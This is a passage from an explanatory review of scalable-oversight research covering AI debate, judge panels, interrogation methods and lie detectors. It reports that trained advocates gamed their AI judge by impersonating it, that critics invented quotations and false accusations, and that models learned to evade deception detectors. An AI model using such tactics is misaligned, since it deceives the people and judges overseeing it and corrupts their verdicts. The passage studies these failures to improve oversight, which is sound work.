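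The devices, which included jargon and padding, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so an average use of these devices would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection.

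The 88 people who correctly identified which side used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have made them more sceptical. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument manipulative if they have already rejected it. Even if noticing the device did make these judges more sceptical, it wouldn't have made them more accurate, because the devices appeared equally often in true and false accusations.

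Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is much larger than the effect of the devices, but each story used only one speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for people who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence, but nobody has yet tested this in these debates.

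### Training debaters against a judge

Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use, but training could lead debaters to discover such devices themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) examined this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems with answers that software can check. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

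In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The baseline therefore trained a lone advocate, which earlier experiments could only imitate. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share of the votes. Neither version used the correct answers in training.

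The lone advocate learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and then stayed near its peak. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the baseline. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also declined much less than in the baseline. A judge that accepted or rejected nearly everything would have a correlation close to zero, so the critic had preserved the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and hadn't just made it stricter.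 Stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Nearly always siding with the critic amounts to blanket distrust, and gives the solver as little incentive to be right as accepting everything would. One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but because it was rewarded for winning, it learned the same nitpicking as a critic told to attack.

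The critic behaved even worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. It invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, even though the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

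Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers had to handicap it. A critic with few real errors to find may have to invent some. The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest, because Kenton and colleagues also expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

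Another of their tests suggests that the judge is the bottleneck. They used known answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict.

### Quotations and outside research

Invented quotations are among the easier tricks to stop, because software can check every quotation against the source. The story experiments did this and marked the genuine ones. But the mark shows only that the words appear in the source, and a judge may give too much weight to a genuine quotation that has little to do with the question.

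Verification works better with an opponent. A lone consultant can quote a character's claim to be a doctor and leave out the later admission that it was made up. An opponent can quote the admission, and the software will confirm that quotation too. The outcome then depends on how well the honest side chooses its evidence. Khan and colleagues found that most wrong verdicts in debates came from poor arguing by the debater with the right answer, mainly a bad choice of quotations. The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, compared with 5% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. Michael and colleagues judged that in 46% of debate mistakes the honest debater could have made better use of the story.

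Judges can also look for evidence themselves. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

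The suggestions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Access to independent sources evidently isn't enough if the judge bases searches on the advocate's answer. Asking people to research the question before seeing the answer might reduce this problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Holding evidence back

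A judge who has independent evidence can gain more from it by not revealing it at once. Police interviewers call this the Strategic Use of Evidence. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect who was filmed in a shopping centre where a robbery took place. The interviewer asks where the suspect was that day without mentioning the recording. Innocent people tend to be forthcoming, so their accounts usually match it. Guilty people tend to avoid or deny incriminating details, and may change their story once they realise what the interviewer knows.

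The interviewer then reveals the evidence in steps. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, the most successful order is from vague to precise, starting with something like "we have information that you recently visited the station" and ending with the camera, the place and the time. Each step gives a liar another chance to change the story and so contradict an earlier version.

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* calls this method by far the most promising of those that rely on human judgement, although the evidence comes from only eight studies. Interviewers need reliable information beforehand and a lot of time, so the method suits investigations of one or a few suspects but not the screening of large crowds. It aims to improve discernment by producing a difference between honest and dishonest accounts, so that interviewers don't have to guess from demeanour.

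An overseer could question an AI agent in the same way. If the agent reports that its program works, the overseer could ask which tests it ran and which ones failed. Only afterwards would the overseer reveal that the system had kept a log. An honest agent's account should match the log. The labour of questioning would be less of a problem than it is for police, because software could ask the questions. But the method only exposes concealment, so an agent that sincerely misunderstood a test result would pass.

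The judge in the story experiment has no such evidence, but researchers could provide a random extract of 1,400 characters, about 5% of the story, without telling the consultant which part it came from. The extract would rarely contain the decisive passage, but the consultant couldn't know which denials it would contradict. In the earlier example with 20 awkward questions, lying raised the advocate's chance of being believed by 15 percentage points. If the extract exposed one lie in twenty, it would deter lying only if the penalty were more than three times the reward for being believed.

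### Setting uncertain verdicts aside

Another option is to use a verdict only when the judge is confident. Carro and colleagues tried this on the verdicts of people who had read debates about science and technology. Of all the verdicts, 61.3% were right. Of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. The rest must have been right about 56% of the time.

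Such filtering identifies the cases that the judges can handle, but it does not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Its value depends on what happens to the remaining cases. If the overseer treats unresolved claims as false, it will reject most true claims along with the false ones. If it instead sends them to a slower, more reliable check, the filter saves effort without adding much distrust.

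The filter is less promising with a single advocate. Carro and colleagues' participants became much more confident after a consultancy while their accuracy stayed about the same, so a fixed confidence threshold would let through more verdicts with no sign that they were more accurate. Training could make this worse by rewarding an advocate for the judge's certainty.

### Juries and voting

Taking the majority verdict of several judges corrects some of the errors they make independently. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. However, majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most judges. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

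A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes errors of that second kind as a weak point in debate that both the institute and Anthropic had identified. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, diverse juries may reduce this risk, but adding judges who share a bias won't.

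Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel on debates. In weighted voting, each judge's vote counts in proportion to that judge's confidence.

| Panel | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |
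| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% |

Both improvements for people are significant (p = 0.028), and none of the changes for models is. But the table compares panels before and after a debate, so most of the gain for people probably came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in the pooled sample were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, four points below the weighted vote. The researchers also formed the human panels afterwards from individual verdicts. In the model panels, they had given some judges a false belief about the topic and others a true one, with one group or the other larger by a single judge, which left little room for voting to help.

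Discussion among judges improved accuracy less than voting did. People were right 63.0% of the time before they discussed a debate and 62.2% afterwards. Panels of three identical models that had to reach a consensus became less accurate, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. In those panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority only 5%, so the models mostly deferred to the majority. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models.

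Using several copies of one model as judges adds little to using one, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax models. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges by a standard formula for correlated samples, and seven with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

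None of these panels judged a lone advocate. If one did, all the jurors would read the same selective case, so an omission that misled one would probably mislead the others. This would fit Khan and colleagues' earlier finding that repeated votes from one model raised accuracy in debates but not in consultancies. The jurors' errors might be more independent if each juror could question the advocate separately or held a different extract from the source.

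### Lie detectors while training the advocate

Developers can also read an advocate's internal states, which is impossible with a human witness. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a simple classifier to recognise deceptive answers from a model's activations. When they labelled data for further training, they sent flagged answers to a simulated expert and the rest to a cheaper judge who tended to prefer undetected lies. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of undetected deceptive answers after training fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. But a detector trained on a different kind of data could flag so many honest answers that the method became impractical, which is a form of blanket distrust. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026),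 in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of eight earlier detectors failed when a model played a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. All eight failed at least one test of whether they were tracking something other than truth, such as an answer's likelihood or whether it followed instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector only to label data because, in other work they cite, models learned to evade such detectors when training directly penalised them for being caught.
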